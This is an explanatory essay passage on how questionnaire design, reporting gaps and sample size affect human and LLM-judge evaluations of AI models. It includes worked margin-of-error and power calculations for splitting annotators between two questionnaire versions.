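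OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses that comply with the company's safety policies. It advises readers generally not to compare these scores with those in earlier system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. For comparison, OpenAI includes scores for earlier models. This sensibly keeps the measurement fixed, though those scores may come from later versions of the models than the ones first released. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, and if many are borderline, the scores could depend heavily on exactly what the policy allows.

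OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* gives human ratings more prominence. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote answers to health conversations. A separate panel compared these with the models' answers across 3,500 reviewed responses, considering accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and help with health decisions. Naming these qualities is more informative than saying only that physicians preferred one answer. With 3,500 independent judgments, sampling error on a percentage is at most about 1.7 points, so a shift of a few points caused by the wording, scale, answer order or instructions would add more uncertainty than sampling.

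Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used subjective rating scales to judge factual correctness and completeness. They worry that fluent writing makes claims seem truer, and recommend that annotators check individual facts instead.

Research papers often leave out details that readers need. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long text written by language models. They looked for 20 items of information and gave credit for any mention, however brief. The median paper reported seven of the items, and only five papers reported more than 13.

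| Information | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that annotators judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines given to annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence intervals | 9% |

None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The median evaluation had three annotators and 170 outputs, among papers that reported these numbers. Mei and colleagues' own figures are somewhat uncertain. In a test on five papers, their annotators agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, and some of that agreement would have been by chance.

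Missing details also make evaluations hard to repeat, which may be partly why an estimated fewer than 5% are repeatable. But a successful repetition would not show whether the design affected the result. If the first developer in the example reran its questionnaire with new annotators and got 39% again, the figure would be reliable, but the other questionnaire would still give 47%.

### Splitting annotators between two versions

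A developer can measure this kind of sensitivity without buying more judgments. If it has 1,000 annotators, it can randomly assign 500 to each of two versions of the questionnaire that it considers equally reasonable. As in Kern and colleagues' experiment, each annotator should use only one version, and both groups should judge the same items.

Suppose each annotator judges one answer, and the two versions produce harm rates of 39% and 47%. The developer could report:

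- average harm rate: 43%, with a sampling margin of ±3 points
- difference between versions: 8 points, with a margin of ±6 points

The average is about as precise as it would be with a single questionnaire, and the second line shows that the choice of questionnaire may matter more than the sampling error. If the difference had been 1 point ±6, the developer could claim only that the design's effect was probably smaller than about 7 points, not that there was no effect.

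The developer would need about 600 independent judgments for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. The median study that Mei and colleagues examined was too small for this, with 170 outputs. If it collected one judgment on each output and split them between two versions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points.

Annotators usually judge many answers each, and judgments by the same person tend to be alike. If each annotator gives m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the developer has to multiply the number of judgments by

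1 + (m - 1)ρ

If each person makes 20 judgments and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the developer would need about 1,170 judgments from 59 annotators for each version.

A developer ranking two models should compare the gap between their scores under each version. If chatbot X scores 3 points higher than chatbot Y under both, the choice of version doesn't affect their order, even if switching versions moves both scores by 8 points. The difference between the two gaps has a larger margin of error than either gap, so this check needs more judgments than measuring one gap.

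For a reward model, the developer could train one copy on the choices raters made under each version, then count how often the two copies give the highest score to different answers to new prompts. Two copies trained on the same version would also disagree sometimes, so the developer should train two copies on random halves of one version's data to get a baseline.

Reiter and colleagues recommend a similar minimum for LLM judges, in which the same model judges the same items under at least two reasonable designs. They point out that comparing two designs can reveal a problem but can't measure its full extent. Two designs that produce the same result may still share a flaw, such as a page that gives annotators too little time to check facts. If the results differ, the developer still needs gold labels, or a decision about what it meant to ask, to choose between 39% and 47%.
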